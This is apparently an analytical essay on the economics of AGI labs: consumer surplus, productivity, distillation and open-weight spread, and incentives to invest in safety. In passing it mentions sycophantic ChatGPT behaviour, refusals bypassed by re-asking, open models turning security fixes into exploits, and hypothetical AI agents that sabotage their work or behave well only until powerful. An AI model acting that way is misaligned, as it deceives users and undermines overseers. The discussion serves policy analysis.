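By July 2026 the total was $183 billion, according to the Stanford lab. That is about half a per cent of American output. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

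The average depends heavily on a small group of enthusiasts. In March 2026 half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11.50. If everyone had valued it at that amount, the total would have been only $16 billion a year. About 12 per cent of people refused to give it up even for $500. The method caps their value at $500, so they account for about $60 of the $124.50 average.

If those people would really have held out for $1,000, the estimate is much too low. It could also be much too high, because respondents gave up no real money when they turned down a hypothetical $500. The researchers acknowledge this problem and note that people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than other users. They consider the change in the estimate between surveys more reliable than its level, since the same biases probably affected both surveys.

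Some of the value may also depend on other people having AI. A student might demand $200 to give it up while her classmates keep it, but much less if the whole class had to stop. Adding up individual answers would then overstate what the class gains from AI. Nearly half of the people surveyed used AI for work, so part of the surplus is time saved at work. Adding the $183 billion to an estimate of higher productivity would therefore count some of the same benefit twice.

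### Faster workers

Controlled trials provide the clearest evidence that AI makes people more productive. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* that researchers had studied customer support, programming, law, writing and education. In a trial published in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time, and graders rated their work higher. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed over 5,000 customer-support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour with it, and the least experienced improved most.

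Not every trial found a gain. In 2025 the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers tasks on software they knew well, and let them use AI on a random selection of the tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer on those tasks. AI coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is no guide to 2026. But the programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, which is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask workers how much time they save.

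The largest recent survey of that kind, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues' *AI and Time at Work* (2026), covered 38,375 American adults, about 20,000 of them workers. A third of the workers said that AI saved them at least an hour a week, but half of all the hours saved went to 8 per cent of workers, who tended to be well paid and senior. Saving an hour also doesn't always add an hour of output. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* notes that some estimates assume people put all the time they save to productive use.

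### Companies and the national figures

Companies report much less benefit from AI than their workers do. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before. The effect could still have grown at the companies that already had one, and competition can pass gains on to customers without raising profits.

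For *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 American executives. The executives thought AI had already made their firms more productive, but the gains the researchers could measure were smaller than the executives perceived. Most firms had done little more than buy AI subscriptions.

Part of the gap between trials and national statistics arises because time savings for some workers can add little to national productivity growth. Suppose a third of workers each save three hours in a 40-hour week, or 2.5 per cent of all hours worked. If half of that time goes into extra output, output per hour rises by 1.25 per cent. Over three years that is about 0.4 per cent a year, which is hard to see in data that statisticians keep revising. Early in 2026 one revision removed about 403,000 jobs from the American figures, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's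 Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. With output unchanged, that alone raises output per worker by about a quarter of a per cent.

There are other reasons too:

- A programmer who writes code twice as fast may still wait a week for someone to approve it.
- Companies spend time reorganising their work before they benefit from a new technology. The statistics record the time but not the better organisation it produces, so measured productivity can fall before it rises.
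- Two law firms that use AI to write longer briefs against each other may both work harder for the same number of verdicts.
- A free chatbot that helps someone fix a boiler adds nothing to GDP, and may reduce it if she would otherwise have called a plumber.

American productivity has grown faster in recent years, and economists disagree about why. Brynjolfsson thinks AI is part of the explanation. Imas now agrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, having changed his mind in March 2026 when revised data showed stronger growth. The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, because most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth, but that this explained little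 of the national improvement, most of which came from a few industries.

The Federal Reserve economists have the better argument about the past, since AI can't have caused growth that preceded it. AI could still be contributing to growth in 2026, but that contribution will be hard to separate from the construction boom. Lichtenberg reports Goldman Sachs figures that put American investment in AI hardware at $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1 per cent of GDP. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone uses it productively, just as NASA's contracts did. Goldman's estimate of 319,000 extra construction jobs is therefore not evidence of a spinoff, and neither is NASA's count of the jobs it supports.

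Even a small productivity gain would be worth a lot. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu, a prominent sceptic, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by less than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He based this on the share of the economy's tasks that he expected AI to perform in 2024, before AI agents could finish a day's programming unsupervised. But 0.66 per cent of American output is over $200 billion a year, more than the estimated consumer surplus.

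### Who keeps the gains

Companies that invent things usually keep very little of the value they create. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2004 estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators captured around 3 per cent of the total gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Competitors copy a new product, its price falls, and the buyers get most of the benefit.

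The AI labs' users are also getting most of the benefit. Collis compared his $97 billion estimate for 2024 with about $7 billion in American revenue and concluded that about 93 per cent of the gains had gone to consumers. For 2025, the Stanford paper used a forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue. Even if all of that had come from Americans, they would have kept about 89 per cent of the gains.

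But Nordhaus's 3 per cent refers to profit, so it shouldn't be compared with revenue. In September 2024, CNBC reported that OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. A company that has lost money so far has captured a negative share of the surplus, and its investors have paid for part of its users' gains. If a lab spends $30 to provide a month of service that it sells for $20, $10 of the customer's gain comes from investors and is not a gain to society as a whole. In 2024 this hardly changed the total, since $5 billion is small beside $97 billion. It matters more in 2026, when companies around the world are on course to invest over $1 trillion in AI. Someone has to earn that money back, but much of it will serve businesses and later years, so it can't simply be subtracted from this year's surplus.

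Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, doubt that consumers will provide the higher profits that investors are counting on later. They examined card payments by 174 million Americans and found that only 2.9 per cent paid for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all on plans costing $30 a month or less. Only 20 to 45 per cent of subscribers stayed with the same provider for a year, and many switched when a rival released a new model. Consumers regard the services as increasingly similar, which makes it hard for any provider to raise its price. This would change if one lab's service became so good that its rivals could not match it. The study excludes business customers, who supplied about 40 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 and about 80 per cent of Anthropic's.

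For a spinoff argument, low profits are good news, because the public gains more than the labs earn.

### Costs to other people

The survey estimates leave out harms, which the four-part test subtracts. Economists have measured some of the harm to workers. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that employers attributed to AI. Goldman also found that displaced workers now take about five weeks longer to find a job, with those aged 35 and over affected most (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

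If all 208,000 people lost an extra five weeks of work at $1,200 a week, the cost would be about $1.2 billion, which is tiny compared with the benefits to users. But this estimate leaves out people whom companies never hired, as well as lower pay in the next jobs of those who lost work, which can last for years and cost far more than the weeks of unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records covering millions of workers and found no general loss of jobs. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with other occupations. The gap comes mainly from less hiring, not more dismissals.

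They don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI became common. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says it is too early to conclude that AI has harmed particular groups of workers. But AI has probably had some effect, because the gap has widened steadily and is concentrated in jobs where AI replaces tasks rather than assisting with them. Nobody has a credible estimate of that effect in dollars.

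The effects on electricity have been partly measured. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres of all kinds used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 per cent by 2028. Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor for the grid that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states, calculated in 2025 that data centres had added $9.3 billion to what customers there would pay for a year of reserve generating capacity. Households feel that cost, but much of the money goes to the owners of power stations, so it is mostly a transfer from one group to another, like the pay rises Goolsbee found among scientists. Pollution from the extra generation is a loss to everyone and needs to be added separately.

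Carollo and colleagues found a similar effect on other prices. Data centres buy so many memory chips that chip prices have risen, and together with higher software prices this has raised headline inflation. AI may therefore make laptops more expensive even for people who have never used a chatbot.

There is no estimate of the total for the most serious alleged harms to users. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following an earlier suit by Florida. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The courts have not yet decided these cases, and even proof of individual deaths would not show how common such harm is, or how many people a chatbot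 had helped through a crisis. Surveying users can't settle this either, because someone whose delusion a chatbot reinforced may be especially unwilling to give up the chatbot for $500.

### How much later it would have come

The survey asked people about losing every AI tool at once, so the $183 billion is the value of having chatbots compared with having none. No single lab can take credit for much of it, because its users could switch to a rival's similar model.

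The AGI labs' combined contribution is the value of getting the technology sooner. Suppose that without companies aiming at AGI, the same tools would have arrived two years later. Americans in 2026 would then have about what they had in 2024, which was worth $97 billion a year, instead of tools worth $183 billion. The labs' contribution in 2026 would be the difference, $86 billion. It would be $67 billion if the labs sped things up by one year, and nearly the whole $183 billion if they did so by five, because the public had no comparable chatbots in 2021.

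The best evidence for a short head start is that other companies were close. Google announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public. Meta released a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, in August 2022, more than a year before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, adopted AGI as a goal. BlenderBot 3 was much less capable than ChatGPT, which appeared that November. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public four months after ChatGPT, so it must have had most of the technology already.

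Google had a profitable search business to protect and acted only once OpenAI forced it to, which is evidence for a longer head start. Without a rival, it might have waited several more years, or used language models only to improve its search results. The head start may also have grown since 2022, as the labs kept building larger models ahead of demand. A head start of one to five years fits this history, and two or three seems most likely, but nobody can check what would have happened without OpenAI.

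A longer head start also costs more. The extra $697 billion a year that Americans invest in AI hardware could have gone into ordinary factories, houses and equipment. At the 7 per cent return on ordinary capital that Fieldhouse and Mertens use for comparison, one year of that investment would have yielded about $49 billion in every later year. Some of the money would not otherwise have gone into American investment, and some of the hardware is unrelated to AGI labs. Even so, the forgone returns on two years of such spending could exceed the $86 billion that consumers gain from a two-year head start. The strong claim, that near-term benefits alone justify the labs' work, therefore depends on productivity gains that workers report but national figures do not yet clearly show.

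## How AI capabilities spread beyond the labs

Other companies copy the labs quickly, which shortens the labs' head start. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an *open-weight* model, meaning that anyone could download its weights, the roughly three trillion numbers that training had produced. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier.

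An AI advance can spread through a model's weights, but rivals also learn from papers, from people who change jobs, from using the product, and sometimes just from hearing that something can be done.

### Papers, people and proof that it works

A published method reaches every competitor on the same day, but a lab can easily prevent this by not publishing. Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. Labs have since become much more careful about what they publish. In 2020 OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 and the mix of text it was trained on. OpenAI left both details out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Not long afterwards, a speaker in a ChinaTalk interview described the large labs' work as "closed-door research now". The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on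 generative AI for six months.

Outsiders can't count the papers that labs chose not to publish, so the size of the decline in publishing is unknown. One indication is how well outsiders can estimate the computing power used to train a model. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and, two days later, the closed GPT-5. Epoch AI rates its estimate as "confident" for gpt-oss-120b and "speculative" for GPT-5. Companies that publish weights also withhold information. None of the 16 notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with a full account of the training data.

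Researchers who leave a lab take knowledge that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed. California law voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so labs there can't do much about this by contract, but they can pay people to stay. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts a junior researcher's pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab. Staff move from the big labs to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but they also move the other way. How much time a new hire saves a rival is unknown.

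Of the ways capabilities spread, labs have the least control over imitation. Once one team has shown that something works, others know that their own attempts will probably succeed. Academics came close to matching AlphaFold within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, several labs followed within months, some using several times less computing power. OpenAI could have prevented this only by keeping o1 to itself.

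A rival that knows the method still has to run its own training, which may take three months, while the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI also found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) spend much more on computing for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy what works.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Paid access lets customers use a capability without learning how to produce it. Access can start on the day a model is released, and the lab can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. But customers can keep the model's outputs, and a rival can train its own model on them.

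*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Labs use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. DeepSeek's R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics contest, has been used to train several smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 per cent. Distillation can therefore transfer much of a model's ability, provided that the model being trained is large enough.

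Distillation also doesn't need much data. About 4 billion *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write, can be enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a lab get close to the best models with several times less computing power. That would narrow the tenfold gap between the richest labs and their poorer rivals, but probably not close it. The student model also needs *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error, and a rival has to build and pay for that itself.

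A lab can slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts or by selling its best model only to selected customers, but either measure is likely to reduce its sales.

### The accusation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, partly by sharing premium subscriptions among developers and by sending requests through resellers that get round geographic restrictions. They allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. They also call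 DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data.

Some details can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 first came out. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

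The distillation may still have happened despite these slips. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies of it earlier in the year. But the agencies also claim that distillation is the core of how these companies develop models, which is harder to believe if Epoch AI is right about how much it saves.

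China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, since American companies distil models too. In a July statement, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. The US administration answers that the method matters. It accepts small-scale or authorised distillation as normal but regards large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

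The agencies advised labs to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that customers the lab wrongly suspects will get worse answers without knowing it.

Capabilities also flow back to American companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines used another Kimi model to generate early training data. If the agencies are right about Moonshot, some of the capabilities these companies got from Kimi may have originated at OpenAI or Anthropic.

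### How far behind open-weight models are

For each open-weight release, Raschka looked back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. He used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI has its own index, and Mozilla used data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

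Others have looked only at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated company networks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry used a hacking index from Epoch AI (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Finally, *How far behind are open models* compares results on benchmarks with public questions to results on benchmarks with secret ones.

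| Measurement | What it tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
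| *How far behind are open models* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The lag between open-weight models and the leading closed models shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's average rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, while AISI's figure for hacking fell from the 6 to 10 months measured through most of 2025. The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that open-weight models are somewhat less capable than their headline scores indicate, perhaps because their developers train with the public tests in mind.

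The same lag in months is also a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. By Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open models can.

These figures compare only released models. A lab may have had a capability privately for months before releasing it, so its real lead over open-weight models may be longer than the table shows.

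### The same channels carry the hazards

Fast copying makes it harder to work out what would have happened without the leading labs. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, Kimi's release a few months later is poor evidence that the capability would have been developed anyway. In that case, the leading labs would deserve some credit for Kimi's benefits to users and some blame for its misuse.

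Low prices help both groups. AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro on hacking tasks that both models always solved. V4-Pro occasionally refused, but the testers got round this by asking again. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, after the fixes were public but before users had received them.

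Supporters of open release point to people whom no AGI lab would serve. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on a phone with no signal. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending records to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. Safety researchers also need weights for some of their work. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a hack, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

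The main argument for restricting model weights is that a release can't be undone. A lab that discovers a dangerous use of its closed model can block it the same day. Once the weights are public, people can remove the safeguards and run unmonitored copies. The Next Web also quotes Papadatos, a critic of Delangue's view, who adds that attackers adapt faster than defenders. In Papadatos's example, a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, but a hospital can't.

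Open release should be judged by how much it adds to paid access, though both sides tend to argue about the total effect of AI. If no one published weights, most of the chatbot users in the surveys would lose little except through higher prices, while the farmers and the broadcaster would lose nearly all the benefit they get from AI. The harm from a release also depends on what attackers could already download. A second model of the same ability adds little danger, so the first company to release one makes the important decision.

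For hacking, that company has recently been Z.ai. An American lab that keeps its own weights private therefore delays attackers by months, not permanently. The delay is still useful because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get equivalent ones.

The lag between closed and open-weight models also limits how long a lab can spend on safety without losing its lead. Suppose a lab wants six months to study a new model's dangerous abilities. If it sells the model during that time, an open-weight model may match it after three or four months. If it keeps the model private, rivals can't distil it, but the lab gives up the revenue and another closed lab may release a comparable model first.

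### Taking out the hacking

Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, to share the model's benefits without all of its dangers. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The lower score was still well above the previous Kimi model's 33 per cent.

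Removing the material reduced the improvement by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have been. The rest presumably came from the model getting better at programming in general, since finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing one. To remove the rest, Moonshot might have had to make the model worse at what its customers want.

It is still a better safeguard than teaching a model to refuse, which people with the weights can often undo easily. To restore the lost skill, someone would have to collect suitable material and train the model on it, which should deter amateurs more than a government. The method may work better for dangers that depend on specialised facts, such as how to grow a particular pathogen, because a model can't learn those just by practising ordinary coding.

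### What the earlier programmes would predict

Openness had the best evidence of the three design features that might explain why some programmes' results spread. The AGI labs keep their methods secret but let nearly anyone buy access to their models on standard terms. This access resembles Bell's transistor licences, which worked well even though companies had to pay for them. Like Bell, the labs also try to protect their own market. The labs do this by forbidding customers to use a model's answers to build a competing model.

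Spillovers to rivals have been larger than Bell's example would predict. That example suggests large spillovers to other industries and small ones to rivals. But OpenAI can't stop a developer from switching to Kimi the way Bell could stop competitors from selling telephones to its local companies. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter isn't typical of the whole market, because most Claude users don't go through it.

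Most of the labs' effort goes into building products rather than basic research, which weakens the case that their work will produce spinoffs. But the argument for basic research was that it helps many industries, and a general model does that even when the work behind it is applied. Secrecy is more likely to hurt science, because university researchers who want to find out why a model works need its weights, and often its training data, while engineers can use the model without knowing why it works.

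Labs decide what to train with paying customers in mind, and users then decide what to try. This should produce many uses that no lab planned, but abilities that few people will pay for, such as speaking te reo Māori, are likely to be neglected. Open weights fill part of that gap because a Māori-language broadcaster, for example, can adapt a model without a lab's permission.

The wartime research office kept its inventions secret while an enemy could use them and made them available afterwards. A lab could make a similar compromise by selling a model first and releasing its weights a year later. By then rivals would probably have released something as good, so publishing the weights would add little danger, and researchers could still study a model that had once been the best in the world.

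## What spillovers mean for investment in AI safety

A lab that spends six months studying a new model's dangers pays for the study and may lose sales while it waits, but most of the people it protects are not its customers. Arrow's argument about research therefore applies to safety too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many harms from AI are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, which gives companies less reason to prevent them.

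Suppose that some safety work costs C and brings benefits worth B to everyone, of which the lab receives a fraction f. The lab will do the work only if

fB > C + D

where D is the profit it loses because the work delays its product or makes it less attractive. Most of D is not a loss to society, because a rival makes the sales instead. So when B is well above C but fB is below C + D, the work is worth doing and the lab won't do it.

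For example, a method for catching AI agents that sabotage their own work might cost $100 million to develop and prevent $1 billion of harm. A lab whose share of the benefit, f, is 5 per cent gets $50 million, so it doesn't pay for the method. If customers will pay extra for reliable agents, f might be 15 per cent. The lab then gets $150 million and develops the method, unless the delay costs it more than $50 million in profit.

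Labs could also share the cost. If four of them paid $25 million each, the method would be worth developing for every lab that gets 5 per cent of the benefit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. But joint research doesn't reduce D unless the labs also agree to wait for the results.

For everyday faults, f may be fairly large. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a lab that sells access to companies that build products on its model. The lab gains from making the model safer even if accidents never damage its reputation, but how much it invests depends heavily on how those companies compete.

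For catastrophes, f is tiny. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the United States would be worth about $34 trillion. Shareholders in a lab worth $1 trillion would avoid $10 billion in expected losses, or 0.03 per cent of the $34 trillion. The founders' wish to stay alive is probably a stronger motive than the share price.

### Racing and shared danger

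*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs moving from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs make this transition in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If all three labs are subject to a common limit on the share of computing power they use for capability research, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1 per cent.

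In the model, labs race because each bears only part of the danger its speed adds, and because the first to arrive has a better chance of winning the market. If the contest for the market is removed first, over 90 per cent of the gap in risk closes. Averaging over both orders of removing the two causes, Gan attributes 65 per cent of the gap to the contest.

These figures are only illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest to make labs choose to race at the assumed speed, so the model can't show that competition matters more than shared danger.

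In Gan's model, safety spending alone doesn't stop the race. Making every lab devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, instead of an assumed 5 per cent, cuts the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. In September 2026, five leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. In the model, such an agreement can reduce risk, but labs still gain as much from speeding up as they did before.

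Safety research also competes for chips with the services that labs sell. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Cutting capability research as well lowers the chance by less than another percentage point, but only because the model also limits how long a regulator may delay new capabilities. If this is roughly right, some of the near-term benefits in the labs' spinoff argument use computing power that would reduce the risk of catastrophe if it went to safety research.

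### Whether sales help safety

Labs reply that their products make safety research possible by bringing in money, giving researchers the most advanced models to study, and showing how those models behave in ordinary use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and others have to compete with it on safety.

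*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. One per cent of the amount raised would be $1.4 billion. By comparison, in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for research on controlling advanced AI.

The argument about access is weaker than it used to be, because outsiders can study open-weight models that are only months behind the leading models. They still can't examine an unreleased model that a lab uses internally, or see how the lab trained it.

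Advocates of gradual release argue that people adapt better to many small steps than to one large one, and that real use reveals faults that tests miss. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 and later adopted gradual release as a general policy. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. Its tests had not stopped the release, but users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

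That example also shows that the policy works only for faults that people notice quickly and a lab can undo. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, or behaves well only until it has more power, the lab might not get a chance to correct the fault.

Each release also puts pressure on rivals, as ChatGPT's did on Google. OpenAI's own charter warned of a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, and in September 2026 he called for labs to slow down. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI. This suggests Anthropic thinks D is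 too large for one company to bear.

A lab's sales help safety only if the research they pay for reduces the danger from AI by more than the extra competition increases it. Nobody has measured either effect. Sales are most likely to help when the lab spends heavily on safety and its rivals would have moved just as fast if the lab didn't exist.

### What labs spend and promise

The best available figures are rough counts of people. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 staff. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

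The count depends on who qualifies. It might include someone who makes a chatbot more polite but exclude an engineer who spends half her time preventing misuse. Headcount also leaves out computing power, which can cost more than the salaries of the people using it.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people across companies, universities and charities worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. It puts the number doing non-technical work, such as policy, at 500, up from 100. The AGI labs are also growing.

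Publications are a poor proxy for how much AI labs spend on safety research. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. But labs now keep many of their capability methods secret, which raises safety's share of what they publish even if they do no more safety research.

The labs' record of keeping promises is mixed at best. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. A former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) said that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

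Other labs have retreated too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that a panel of reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. The panel gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which contains the grades, nevertheless credits OpenAI with a broader set of risk tests and more work with outside testers. The condition above would predict this pattern, since testing a model costs a lab much less than pausing.

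A company can also adopt a legal form that gives it a wider duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. This duty allows its directors to act as if f were larger, but doesn't specify by how much. The filing also warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

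### A safety method that became a product

Safety research also has spinoffs, and the most important is training from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a model to predict people's choices and rewarded the robot for movements that this model rated highly. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

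OpenAI later used the same method to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT came out later that year, and every large lab now uses some form of the method.

Training models with human feedback was a spinoff from safety to capability, and it's hard to say whether it made the world safer. Labs use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, which started the race that many safety researchers now want to slow. Companies would probably have found something similar eventually, because customers want a model that does what they ask.

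The method can also reward flattery, because people like being agreed with. OpenAI partly blamed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Safety research that would happen anyway

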